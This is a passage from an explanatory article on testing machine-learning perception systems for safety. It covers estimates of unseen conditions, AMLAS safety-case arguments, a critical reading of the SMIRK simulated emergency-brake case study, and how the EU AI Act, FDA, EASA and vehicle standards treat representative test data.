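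The measures did better at detecting variety. They tracked how varied the inputs were in 26 of 33 set-ups, and how many categories the inputs came from in 30. A team with access to the model's internals could therefore use low neuron coverage as a simple warning that its test set lacks variety, but high coverage is poor evidence that the set has no important gaps.

### Estimating how much is missing from the list

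A random sample of real use can reveal conditions missing from both the list and the data, which these counts cannot. The easiest check is to count the sampled cases that don't fit the list. If 30 of 2,000 random encounters involve a snow-covered sign and the list doesn't include snow, about 1.5% of use falls outside the list, and the team can add snow to it.

This still leaves the conditions that happen not to appear in the sample. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a simple way to estimate how common they are. If a random sample contains n cases, and f₁ kinds of case appear in it exactly once, the probability that the next case will be of a new kind is about

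f₁ / n.

Suppose a reviewer sorts the 2,000 encounters into 40 kinds, such as "ordinary", "snow on the sign" and "sign held by a road worker", and 12 of these kinds appear only once. The estimate is then 12/2,000 = 0.6%. This is the share of encounters whose kind would have been new to someone who had seen the other 1,999.

The standard error is roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of kinds that appear exactly twice. If f₂ is 5, this is about 0.23 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be between 0.1% and 1.1%.

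This estimate can be used to work out how much unseen kinds could add to the weighted failure rate. Suppose the team tests the detector properly on all 40 known kinds and finds a weighted failure rate of 0.2%. If the detector also failed on every case of an unseen kind, its failure rate in use would be about 0.8%, or 1.3% at the upper end of the estimate's range. Unseen kinds could then cause more failures than all the known ones, so a larger random sample may be more useful than further tests on known kinds.

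The estimate does not measure how many unseen kinds there are. The missing 0.6% could be a dozen kinds that each occur about once in 2,000 encounters, or thousands of much rarer ones, and some could be far more dangerous than others. The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewer sorts the cases. If every encounter counted as its own kind, the estimate would be 100%. It covers only differences the reviewer notices. A reviewer sorting chest X-rays by type of disease would not have counted "no chest drain" as a kind, so the estimate would have missed the network's dependence on drains.

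### How long until every kind has appeared?

A related approach is to estimate how large a sample must be to contain every kind. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after someone who buys packets containing one random coupon each until the set is complete. If 40 kinds are equally common, it takes about 171 random cases on average to see them all, because the last few kinds take the longest to appear. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues applied this idea to recorded driving in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019).

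Real scenarios are not equally common, and the rarest determine how long the search takes. If there are k kinds and each makes up at least a share p of use, the probability that a sample of n cases misses any of them is at most

k(1 − p)ⁿ.

For 40 kinds of scenario that each occur at least once in 10,000 encounters, a sample of about 67,000 encounters has at least a 95% chance of including them all. However, the team has to assume a value for p, the minimum frequency. If another kind occurs once in a million encounters, the same sample has about a 94% chance of missing it. The result therefore supports a claim about scenarios above a certain frequency, but does not show that the list is complete. For safety, the team would have to choose p by working out how rare a dangerous scenario must be for its risk to be tolerable.

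### Why a hand-picked set can't measure its own gaps

Both methods assume that chance alone determines which cases enter the sample. A verification set chosen to make the model fail breaks this assumption. Suppose testers collect 100 images of each of five hard conditions. No condition appears exactly once, so f₁ is zero and the formula gives an estimate of zero for what is missing. If they instead collect one image of each of 500 unusual conditions, f₁/n is 100%. Neither figure measures what the set leaves out of real driving, because the testers decided how often each condition would appear.

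Automatic searches cause a subtler version of this problem. In fuzzing, a program generates huge numbers of inputs to try to make another program crash. Some fuzzers adapt as they run, by keeping the inputs that reached new parts of the code and varying them. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz showed in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the usual estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk for these fuzzers. The fuzzer gets better at reaching new code, so its early results understate its chance of finding something new later. An engineer who trusted the estimate could stop far too soon. The researchers developed estimators that allow for this, but the same correction doesn't work for a team of people looking for awkward photographs, because their procedure isn't regular enough.

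A failure search that stops finding new failures is weak evidence that few remain. From the hard cases alone, the team can't tell whether there are few failures left to find or the testers have run out of ideas.

This is another reason to spend part of the budget on random data. If the team draws 5,000 of its 10,000 images at random from real use and 15 kinds appear only once among them, it can estimate that unseen kinds make up about 0.3% of use. It should calculate this from the random images alone, not the hard cases. It can do the same within a condition. With a random sample of images from dense fog, for example, it can estimate how often a car in dense fog will meet something the sample doesn't contain.

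The sample has to come from the use that the claim is about. If the recordings come only from summer, they contain no snow, and f₁/n describes only the unseen kinds of summer driving. A sample also can't reveal kinds that don't exist yet, such as next year's road sign design, so the team has to repeat the estimate with new recordings after release.

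## How does a safety case argue about conditions that were not tested?

Test results give no direct evidence about a condition that is missing from the verification data. A safety case can still be acceptable if the team names the missing condition and explains why the remaining risk is tolerable. For example, a car may never drive in that condition, or another component may prevent the harm. The AMLAS verification argument has a place for such explanations.

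### The claims behind a test result

AMLAS draws its argument patterns in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram that places each claim above the claims or evidence supporting it. The verification pattern starts from claim G5.1, that the model satisfies an ML safety requirement. The team fills in one copy of the pattern for each requirement, so the stop-sign detector needs one for the required average precision of 0.90 and another for keeping that precision in rain, fog and the other listed conditions.

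A team that relies on testing has to support four further claims. The table lists them with the numbers that Paterson and colleagues use. The examples of evidence and doubt are invented.

| Claim | Evidence for the stop-sign detector | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| G5.2: verification was independent of development | A record of who had access to the images | A tester described some failing images to a developer |
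| G5.5: the test results show that the requirement is met | Average precision in each condition | Only 20 images show heavy fog |
| G5.9: the data is sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in the operating context | A written justification of the data | No image shows a snow-covered sign |
| G5.6: the test platform represents the one in use | A comparison of the two computers and their software | The car runs a compressed version of the model |

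A perfect score supports only G5.5, and the team deals with untested conditions under G5.9. G5.9 refers to the intent of the requirement because images can match the wording without serving its purpose. For example, the stop-sign requirement lists four levels of fog, and a team could cover them all with photographs in which the fog is behind the sign. The detector would pass, although the requirement is meant to ensure that the car can detect signs through fog.

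The evidence for G5.9 is a written justification of the data. Hawkins and colleagues expect the team to record the range of tests and the reason for each one. They don't say how much data is enough, and Paterson and colleagues list how to justify data from a safety perspective among their open questions.

A safety case can assume the worst about each untested condition and calculate the consequences. Suppose the verification data contain no snow-covered stop signs, and a random sample of driving suggests that these make up 0.1% of the stop signs cars encounter. If cars pass a million stop signs a day and the detector misses every snow-covered one, it misses 1,000 a day. If a map in the car shows 99% of the junctions with stop signs, and is no less complete in snowy places, about 10 of those 1,000 signs are missing from the map too. The team can then compare this number with the number the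 hazard analysis permits. The team does not need to test in snow, but it does need evidence for both percentages and for the assumption that map errors are unrelated to snow.

Even when the test images are good, the results may not hold in the car if the model was tested on a different platform. In the stop-sign example, developers build the model with one software library, but the car's small computer needs a lighter library that stores the model's numbers less precisely. Paterson and colleagues therefore have the team rerun the verification on the car's hardware.

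### Recording doubts

AMLAS uses *assurance claim points* to mark where an argument needs further support. Each one is a black square on a link in the diagram and leads to a separate argument about how far to trust that link. Hawkins and colleagues put these squares on the links that connect the claim that the model satisfies its requirements to the model and to the data. An assessor can then read the main argument without interruption and follow the square on the data link to check whether the data can be trusted.

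Safety engineers also use *defeaters*, which are recorded reasons why a claim might be false or poorly supported. The AMLAS verification pattern doesn't include them, but a team can add them. One defeater might be that a test car missed a snow-covered sign last winter, which is evidence against the claim itself. Another might be that all the fog images come from one valley, which doesn't change the test results but is a reason to doubt that they apply to fog elsewhere. The team can answer a defeater with new evidence, weaken the claim until the defeater no longer applies, or leave the defeater open and justify the risk.

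An open defeater is more useful to an assessor than a statement that the data is "considered sufficient", because it identifies what could be wrong and what evidence would settle the matter. But a long list of answered defeaters can be misleading, because a team can fill it with easy doubts and can't include doubts that nobody has thought of.

The main criticism of safety cases is that they can persuade readers without proving that the system is safe. Their writers usually want permission to release the system, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. A capable writer can find a plausible justification for almost any gap. The diagram may also make the argument look more rigorous than it is, because no calculation determines how strongly a piece of evidence supports the claim above it.

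Defenders of safety cases can reply that somebody has to make these judgements anyway, and that written ones are easier to challenge. This seems right, but writing them down helps only if somebody does challenge them. A company could, for instance, pay an outside engineer with no stake in the release date to write defeaters. There is little evidence so far on whether safety cases make learned systems safer. Paterson and colleagues claim only that published uses of AMLAS give some evidence that it is applicable, and they are still running case studies of its effectiveness.

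### Proving what nobody has tested

Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model has a stated property, can cover untested inputs. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues propose DeepCert, a tool that provides evidence from both tests and proofs. Engineers describe fog by a formula with one parameter, ε, which sets the fog level, and combine the formula with the neural network. They can then verify that no fog below a given level makes the network misclassify any image in the verification set. The breaking point of 0.5 in the illustrative fog plot is a value of ε.

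A proof covers every level of fog up to the limit, including those between the levels that a series of tests would check. But a proof about 5,000 photographs of signs covers only those 5,000 scenes in artificial fog.

The level also has to correspond to real driving conditions. Suppose ε is the share of contrast that fog removes. A sign 80 metres away loses half its contrast when visibility is about 350 metres, which is fairly light fog, so a detector that fails when ε exceeds 0.5 would fail on many foggy mornings. Hawkins and colleagues note that a user can learn little about how a network performs in rain from a proof that allows each pixel to change by up to 0.06.

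The other obstacle to proof is size. Hawkins and colleagues cite a proof that a network advising uncrewed aircraft on how to avoid collisions gives no inconsistent alerts within its alert regions. That network takes a handful of numbers as input, whereas one frame of high-definition video contains over six million. As of 2025, according to Paterson and colleagues, proof methods did not scale to the networks used in many industrial applications. For most networks that process camera images, a proof can therefore support the tests on a small part of the problem but can't replace them.

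### Keeping the system out of untested conditions

If the team can't test a condition, it can exclude that condition from the operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector developed for daylight only. The car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

This works because the car can measure light without relying on the detector. It can't avoid half-hidden stop signs in the same way, since it would have to detect a sign to know that a branch covers part of it. Exclusion therefore works well for darkness or heavy rain but poorly for most features of individual objects.

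Leaving the operating domain also takes time. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 70 km/h travels nearly 200 metres before they do, and the light may be fading. The detector has to keep working in light somewhat worse than the domain's official limit, so the verification data should include images from just outside the domain.

For conditions that nobody thought to exclude, engineers can add a monitor that rejects inputs too different from the training data, or they can use the model's own confidence in its answer. But a model can be confident and wrong, and it may fail on inputs that resemble the training data and succeed on ones that don't. A sign behind a branch, for example, may resemble hundreds of training images that the model also gets wrong. The safety case should therefore include measurements of both the monitor's correct rejections and its wrong ones.

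### Backups and repeated chances

A backup that doesn't fail in the same conditions as the model can make a gap in testing tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues accept that a backup without machine learning may reduce how much has to be proved about the learned component. They also allow a person to be the backup, but warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

Repeated images of the same object are a weaker kind of backup. In one example, a pedestrian detector has to be right 80% of the time, and the car uses the majority result from a series of frames. If errors in five frames were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But if the detector found only 40% of pedestrians in some untested condition, the majority would find only 32%. Voting makes performance worse where the detector is usually wrong, so a team can't use it to excuse a gap in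 the data without knowing that the detector is usually right in the untested condition.

### Releasing in stages

A limited release can reveal conditions that the team missed. Hawkins and colleagues describe *shadow deployment*, in which the new system runs in the real environment while an established system stays in control. They also suggest a six-month hospital trial in which clinicians make the diagnoses and can overrule the model.

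These trials limit the harm, but they can miss rare conditions and errors that both systems share. A trial of 5,000 encounters has only about a 39% chance of including a condition that occurs once in 10,000. In shadow deployment, engineers can study the cases on which the two systems disagree, but this comparison will not reveal a case that both get wrong in the same way.

The team must keep monitoring the system after release. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks performance during operation and can switch the system to a safer mode, from offline monitoring, which checks for changes that make the requirements themselves unsuitable. Online monitoring of a stop-sign detector is hard because the detector's output doesn't show that it missed a sign. The car needs another source of information to detect the miss, such as a map or the driver braking suddenly.

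Offline monitoring of a deployed system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer revealed a hazard that the engineers had not identified at the design stage. The model could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on its map. The engineers went back to the hazard analysis because more verification data would not have supplied the missing requirement. The drawback of monitoring is that people have already been exposed to a hazard by the time anyone records it.

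### A complete safety case for a simulated brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes one of the few safety cases for a learned component that outsiders can check in detail, because the team published the software, the data and the argument. SMIRK is an emergency brake for a car in a driving simulator. When radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the object resembles the training data, and the car doesn't brake if it doesn't.

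The team limited SMIRK's operating domain to rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The test platform claim is easy to support because the system is meant to run only in the simulator. The team warns against putting it in a real vehicle.

The simulator had eight human figures. The developers used three for the development data and two for the internal test. The verification data contained the other three: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The team also divided simple objects by shape, with cylinders for development, spheres and cones for the internal test, and cubes and pyramids for verification. Engineers from a company that did not help build the model led the verification.

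Each figure went through the same 616 scenarios. In most, the figure crossed the road at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances from the car, and in the rest it moved along the road. This produced 208,884 verification images. The table compares the network with and without the anomaly detector.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
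| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Runs of five images with at least two misses, within 80 m | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone had too many false positives. With the anomaly detector, every figure was within its limit, and the team concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

### What SMIRK's averages hid

The team also grouped the results by conditions such as distance, speed, sex and age. One group contained "occluded" pedestrians, whose bounding box touched the edge of the image as they entered or left the camera's view. In the internal test, this group accounted for 778 of the 139,526 images but 169 of the 191 misses. The network missed 22% of these pedestrians and less than 0.02% of the others.

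The verification data showed the same weakness. The network missed 165 of 1,031 occluded pedestrians (16%), and the anomaly detector raised this to 226 (22%). The limit for missed pedestrians within 50 metres is 7%, but the team applied it to the average over all images. The team recorded the problem in a log of erroneous behaviour and called it expected. A stronger argument would show that the next few images always come soon enough for the car to stop. "Occluded" also has a narrow meaning here, and a pedestrian can be in this group without being behind anything.

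The false positive rate depends even more on the mix of images. Subtracting the images of the three human figures from the total leaves exactly 1,000, which must come from the scenarios with cubes and pyramids. Subtracting the false positives in the same way shows that 456 of the network's 990 false positives at all distances came from these 1,000 images. Their false positive rate was therefore about 46%, compared with 0.47% for the whole set. If half the images had come from these scenarios, the overall rate would have been about 23%.

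Most of the other false positives were images of the child in which the network's box overlapped the true one too little to count as correct. These fall outside the hazard that the limit is meant to control, because braking for a child would have been right. That hazard comes from the simple objects, which made up less than 0.5% of the set.

The anomaly detector rejected all 456 of these false positives. This is good evidence that it can reject cubes and pyramids, but weaker evidence that it would reject dogs or letterboxes. The team acknowledges that the simulator contains only what someone has added to it, and that this severely limits the variety of non-pedestrian objects.

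### The cost of rejecting unfamiliar input

The anomaly detector also rejected real pedestrians. The group results in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* show which ones, because the verification set contains only one figure of each kind. Each figure appears in about 67,600 images.

| Figure | Missed by the network alone | Missed with the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
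| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Nearly all the additional misses were of the construction worker, perhaps because his clothes differed from those of the three figures in the development data. They were also all within 50 metres of the car. The system missed him in nearly 9% of the roughly 29,000 images that show him at that range. This is above the 7% limit, but the average over the three figures was only 3.2%. Under the robustness requirements, SMIRK must also recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. The team analysed the child's results as the most troublesome and did not discuss the worker's.

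These errors could be more dangerous because once the anomaly detector rejects an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show. A single mistake can therefore stop the car from braking for the worker at all. In tests of the whole car, SMIRK braked for him in all four of his scenarios and in four slightly altered versions. But if the fault affected 9% of encounters, there would be about a 47% chance that all eight tests would miss it, assuming they were independent.

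The team preferred misses to false alarms because, according to its hazard analysis, a driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses but can do nothing if the car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind. This is a fair argument if the driver is paying attention. Paterson and colleagues mention a wildfire alert system that could similarly miss a real emergency or report a false one. In such systems, a monitor that reduces one hazard may increase the other, so the safety case needs figures for both.

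The anomaly detector examines an object only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so it can remove false alarms but can't recover a pedestrian the network missed. An early version processed the whole image and showed promise in detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not distinguish simple objects from pedestrians. The final version examines only the object and is switched off for anything within 10 metres, where its results were unreliable.

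Most of the cases in which the system missed the child fall outside the safety claim. Of the 4,329 misses, 4,035 were at more than 80 metres from the car, where the child is only a few pixels tall and the system missed about one image in four. The 80-metre cutoff looks reasonable for a stationary pedestrian, since a car travelling at 70 km/h is 78 metres away four seconds before impact. However, the operating domain also includes pedestrians running at up to 15 km/h. If a child runs straight towards the car at that speed, they are 94 metres apart four seconds before impact. About 0.6 seconds would then pass before the child came within the range where the team tested the system's results against its limits.

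### Errors in the argument itself

The published documents contain two discrepancies that bear on the criticism that safety cases persuade readers without proving that a system is safe. In one, the requirement for runs of five images first appears with a limit of 1%, but the test results use 3%. SMIRK's result with the anomaly detector was 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but would have failed the 1% limit. The difference may be a typing error or a deliberate change, and the safety case should specify which.

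The other discrepancy is in the tests of the whole car. The team listed 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and direction, then used a program to choose 25 scenarios that were supposed to cover every pair of values. Twenty-five scenarios are too few, because the six pedestrians and five directions alone make 30 pairs. The published list contains 21 of those pairs, and the woman in business clothes is the only pedestrian who runs straight towards the car.

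That scenario ended in one of the two collisions. The pedestrian started 20 metres away, and the car hit her at 15.99 metres per second after starting at 16.00. A car that braked hard for most of the last second before impact would normally lose much more speed, so the result needs an explanation. The scenario still counted as a pass because the test required only that SMIRK start to brake. In the other collision, braking reduced the speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second.

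The team treated peer review of the paper as a review of the safety case, but these problems remained afterwards. Anyone who does the arithmetic can easily find them, which is a reason to publish safety cases and to pay someone to look for faults in them.

### How hard was SMIRK's test?

The verification data was independent of development in two important respects: other engineers ran the test, and the human figures were new. But the positions, speeds, angles, weather and landscape were the same as in the development data, so a verification image often differs from a training image only in the figure and the clouds. This tests whether the network can recognise people other than the three it trained on, but does little to show where it fails.

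The team's most adversarial decision was to keep the child and the construction worker out of development. Both figures revealed weaknesses that the internal test, which used two adults in ordinary clothes, had not. The team used a regular grid as a starting point for the safety argument and left automatic searches for failures to future work. The team could have added harder cases even within the small operating domain, such as someone in green clothes against a green field, or many more people entering the image close to the car.

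There is also less evidence than the number of images suggests, because the pedestrian images come from only 1,848 separate encounters involving three people. To claim that SMIRK recognises people in work clothes, the team would need images of many different workers, since more images of the same worker would add very little.

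## Do laws and standards accept test data that is not representative?

Most laws and standards on machine learning call for representative test data, and most also allow a separate set of hard cases. A team that tested only on hard cases would have trouble complying with several of these documents. Whether a document accepts unrepresentative data depends largely on what it means by "representative", which few define precisely. AMLAS requires each test case to resemble those met in use, but it lets a team leave out conditions and change their proportions.

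### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts emergency calls by urgency. Article 10(3) requires training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. (The provider is the company that puts the system on the market.)

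The European Commission's *Article 10* reproduces the law as amended in July 2026 and adds a short summary, labelled as not legally binding. The summary leaves out "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", so a provider who relied on it would think the law stricter than it is. The Commission's original 2021 proposal was that strict, and hardly any real data set could have met it.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, the Act defines testing data as data used for an independent evaluation to confirm the system's expected performance before release. AMLAS's verification data fits the requirement for independent evaluation well. It fits the requirement to confirm "expected performance" less clearly, because that phrase most naturally means performance in ordinary use, which a set of hard cases doesn't measure directly.

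Article 10 also covers the test data of high-risk systems built without training a model. The requirement for representative test data therefore can't be justified only by what a model learns from its data, the main argument for balanced development data.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the uses that the Act lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

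Even then, Article 10 would not apply directly to a stop-sign detector in a car. The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own approval laws, but the Commission must take Article 10 into account when it makes new rules on AI under those laws.

### The unfinished European data standard

Article 10 doesn't explain how to measure whether data is sufficiently representative. The draft European standard prEN 18284 should help. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's page on the project, the standard defines metrics and methods for assessing the representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness of test data as well as training data.

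ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the drafting committee aimed to send the text to the Commission by 15 June 2026, before a public consultation. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed the text as under development.

The draft may be close to AMLAS on independence. Davenport (2025), who leads the working group writing the standard, outlined the June 2025 version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. His outline includes a section on the "semantic independence of testing data". The outline doesn't define the phrase, but it suggests that the content must be independent, not just the files. Such a rule would exclude neighbouring slices of one patient's brain scan, which are different files with nearly the same content.

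Companies don't have to follow such a standard, but they have a strong incentive to. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"), as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The first standard to reach this stage, EN 18286, concerns quality management under Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). It doesn't settle what counts as representative data.

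The history of EN 18286 is a reason not to rely on early drafts. ETUC reports that the draft drew 1,288 comments in public consultation and failed to get enough votes, though a revised version has since appeared. Until the Commission lists a data standard, each provider has to defend its own reading of Article 10.

### Would a set of hard cases breach Article 10?

Suppose a company tests its emergency-call software only on 5,000 difficult calls, in which callers whisper, the line breaks up or a child is speaking. The company can hardly claim that these calls represent ordinary emergency calls. It would also struggle to confirm the software's expected performance, because the raw failure rate on difficult calls can be many times the rate in use.

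The company can avoid both problems by adding 5,000 calls drawn at random from real use. Article 10(3) allows data sets to meet the required characteristics individually "or at the level of a combination thereof". The random calls represent real use, and the hard calls provide evidence about conditions that are rare in the random sample.

On a stricter reading of this sentence, "combination" means that the provider pools the sets, and the pooled set would still contain a far larger share of difficult calls than real use does. But the word "sufficiently" and the reference to the intended purpose count against this reading, because they require the data to be fit for that purpose, not to match exact proportions. The company could also weight the pooled results by how common each condition is.

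A much looser reading would let a provider use test data that contains only hard cases, as long as the training data is representative. The wording may allow this, since the sentence refers to training, validation and testing data together. But it seems a poor reading, because representative training data does not confirm how the finished system performs.

Concern for particular groups is a reason to give them a larger share of the test data than they have in actual use. If 1% of emergency callers use a speech aid, a random sample of 1,000 calls contains only about ten of theirs, so the company has to over-represent these callers to learn whether the software treats them safely. If a regulator insisted on exact proportions, Article 10 would protect the groups it mentions less well.

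Other parts of the Act also give a provider reasons to test hard cases. Article 10(2)(h) requires the provider to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set in advance. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect the system's accuracy, and a test on whispered calls can show whether whispering is one of them.

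The instructions must also state the system's level of accuracy. This gives companies an incentive to test on easy calls, because a careful company that declares its result on hard calls will look worse than a competitor that tested only on easy ones. The company should declare the result from the random sample as the expected accuracy and report its results under hard conditions separately. The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so no authority has been able to enforce any of these readings.

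### Medical devices and enriched studies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more experience with this problem because most diseases are rare among the people who are tested for them. In 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published ten principles of good machine-learning practice. Under these principles, data sets should represent the intended patients, training data should be independent of the test data, and testing should take place under clinically relevant conditions. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum adopted its own version in January 2025.

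In the same month, the FDA issued more detailed guidance on AI-enabled devices as a draft. It recommends testing on data independent of the development data, for example from different hospitals, and reporting results for subgroups of patients. FDA guidance is not binding, even in final form. A manufacturer can use another approach that satisfies the law, but it should expect questions if it ignores the guidance.

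The FDA allows some software to be tested on representative patients in unrepresentative proportions. Its guidance on clinical studies of software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, last revised in 2022, accepts *enriched* studies, which contain a larger share of diseased cases than occurs in clinical use. Breast screening finds about five cancers per 1,000 women, so a random sample with 200 cancers would need about 40,000 women. An enriched study could use the same 200 cancers with a few hundred healthy women.

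Enrichment changes only some measures of performance. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are the medical names for recall and precision. Specificity is the share of healthy people the device does not flag, and negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who are healthy. The table compares a hypothetical device's results for 10,000 people in ordinary use and 10,000 in an enriched study.

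| | In use, 1% ill | Enriched study, 50% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 90 of 100 | 4,500 of 5,000 |
| Healthy people flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 250 of 5,000 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | 15.4% | 94.7% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 90.5% |

Sensitivity and specificity stay the same because sensitivity is measured only on ill people and specificity only on healthy people. The predictive values, like the precision of a stop-sign detector, depend on how common the target is. In the enriched study, a flag looks almost conclusive, although five out of six people flagged in ordinary use are healthy. The study also makes an unflagged result look less reassuring than it is.

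Sensitivity stays the same only if the ill people in the study are a fair sample of ill people in general. The FDA guidance also permits manufacturers to enrich a study with cases that doctors find challenging, as long as the cases come from the device's intended population. This is close to AMLAS's approach, but it also changes sensitivity.

Suppose doctors who use the device find 95% of obvious tumours and 60% of subtle ones. If one tumour in five is subtle in practice, their sensitivity is 88%. In a study where half the tumours are subtle, the same doctors using the same device would have a sensitivity of 77.5%.

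The measured benefit of the device also changes. If doctors without the device find 95% of obvious tumours but only 40% of subtle ones, the device raises their sensitivity by 4 percentage points in practice and by 10 points in the study. A hard test set can therefore make a device look both less accurate and more useful than it is. The manufacturer can correct for this by reporting results for obvious and subtle tumours separately and weighting the results by how common each type is in practice.

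Unlike a stop-sign detector, doctors notice when half the patients in a study are ill, and they may become quicker to suspect disease. The FDA guidance warns that enriching a study with ill patients can affect how doctors read the images. Specificity can then fall even though the healthy cases are a representative sample, and reweighting the results can't correct this.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has one of the clearest definitions of "representative", and the one least compatible with a set of hard cases. In its concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024), a data set is representative if the distribution of its main characteristics is similar to that of the inputs in the intended application. It is complete if it covers the operating domain to the extent that the engineers specified.

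Under these definitions, a runway detector's test set would not be representative if half of it showed fog but pilots met fog on only 2% of approaches. EASA deals with this by asking engineers to measure the model's performance on a test set kept separate from the training and validation data, and also to examine its robustness under adverse conditions. The paper distinguishes *edge cases*, in which one feature takes a rare value, from *corner cases*, in which at least two features do so together. Dense fog would be an edge case, and dense fog with a low sun would be a corner case. An AMLAS-style verification set would be suitable evidence of robustness but could not replace the representative test.

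For the more critical functions, someone other than the developer must check that certain objectives have been met, a practice that comes from conventional aviation software. AMLAS also calls for more independent checking as the risk increases.

The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal based on this work, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, as a step towards applying the AI Act's requirements in aviation. The proposal creates no obligations until EASA adopts it.

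The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning (SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324). Compliance with such standards is voluntary, but regulators can recognise one as an acceptable way to meet the law, and most manufacturers then follow it, as they do with the existing standard for aircraft software.

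### Space

Space engineers have less guidance. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) offers guidelines for selecting, preparing and validating data in European space projects. It comes from the ECSS, the body through which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry maintain common standards, but it is supporting material and not itself a standard. It explains that the existing software quality requirements suit deterministic control programs and are not adapted to systems that learn, so each project has to define its own requirements.

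The ECSS handbook excludes software of criticality category A, whose failure could have catastrophic consequences. Missing a hard case would be most serious in that category, and engineers have the least agreed guidance there on which cases to test. For other software, the handbook recommends a "safety cage", a structure around the model that limits what it can do, so the safety argument need not depend entirely on tests of the model.

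### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the road-vehicle standard most similar to AMLAS in how it treats hard cases. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, as when a working detector misses a sign in fog. It divides driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

ISO 21448 supports testing on both hard cases and representative driving, because engineers have to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level. They can stage or simulate a known hazard, such as a half-hidden sign at dusk, as often as they need. To look for unknown hazards, they need methods that don't depend on their list of known ones, such as long drives on ordinary roads. A company that did only one kind of test would leave part of the risk unexamined.

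ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and treats data sets as safety-related products with their own life cycle. The data properties it lists include representativeness, completeness and independence. ISO publishes a PAS, or publicly available specification, quickly to meet an urgent need and may later turn it into a full standard.

Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers at Qualcomm, argue that existing standards give only high-level guidance, and they turn the properties of data into measurable requirements. Some requirements set a minimum number of *unique* objects, such as traffic signs, and others set the amount of data from each country, type of road, weather and time of day.

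Abbaspour and colleagues describe a method for planning data collection that aims at coverage more than at matching real use. It minimises the distance driven while jointly covering as many of the required conditions as possible. A car following such a plan would spend little time on clear motorways once it had enough images of them, although motorways might account for most of its mileage in later use. The resulting data would be more complete than a random sample but less statistically representative.

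UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case, as AMLAS is, and lists at length what the argument should address. Rare events feature prominently because they can add up. If there are 10,000 kinds of unusual event and each occurs once in a million encounters, one encounter in a hundred involves an unusual event. No team could collect a proper sample of each kind, so the argument also has to cover how the vehicle handles surprises and how the company will learn from them after release. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment of the safety case but doesn't set a pass mark for the model.

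All three documents are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. But after an accident, a company may still have to explain in court why it did less than a published standard recommends.

### The demands side by side

| Document | Legal status | What it asks of test data | Who or what must be independent | Are hard cases required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Binding law; high-risk rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Relevant and sufficiently representative; error-free and complete as far as possible | The evaluation; no separate team required | Not by name |
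| FDA guidance | Not binding | Representative of intended patients | Test data, ideally from other hospitals | Allowed |
| EASA concept paper | Not binding; formal proposal in 2025 | Representative and complete for the operating domain | Test data; for critical functions, also the person checking | Yes, in robustness tests |
| ECSS handbook | Advice; excludes category A | Each project sets its own requirements | Each project decides | No binding demand |
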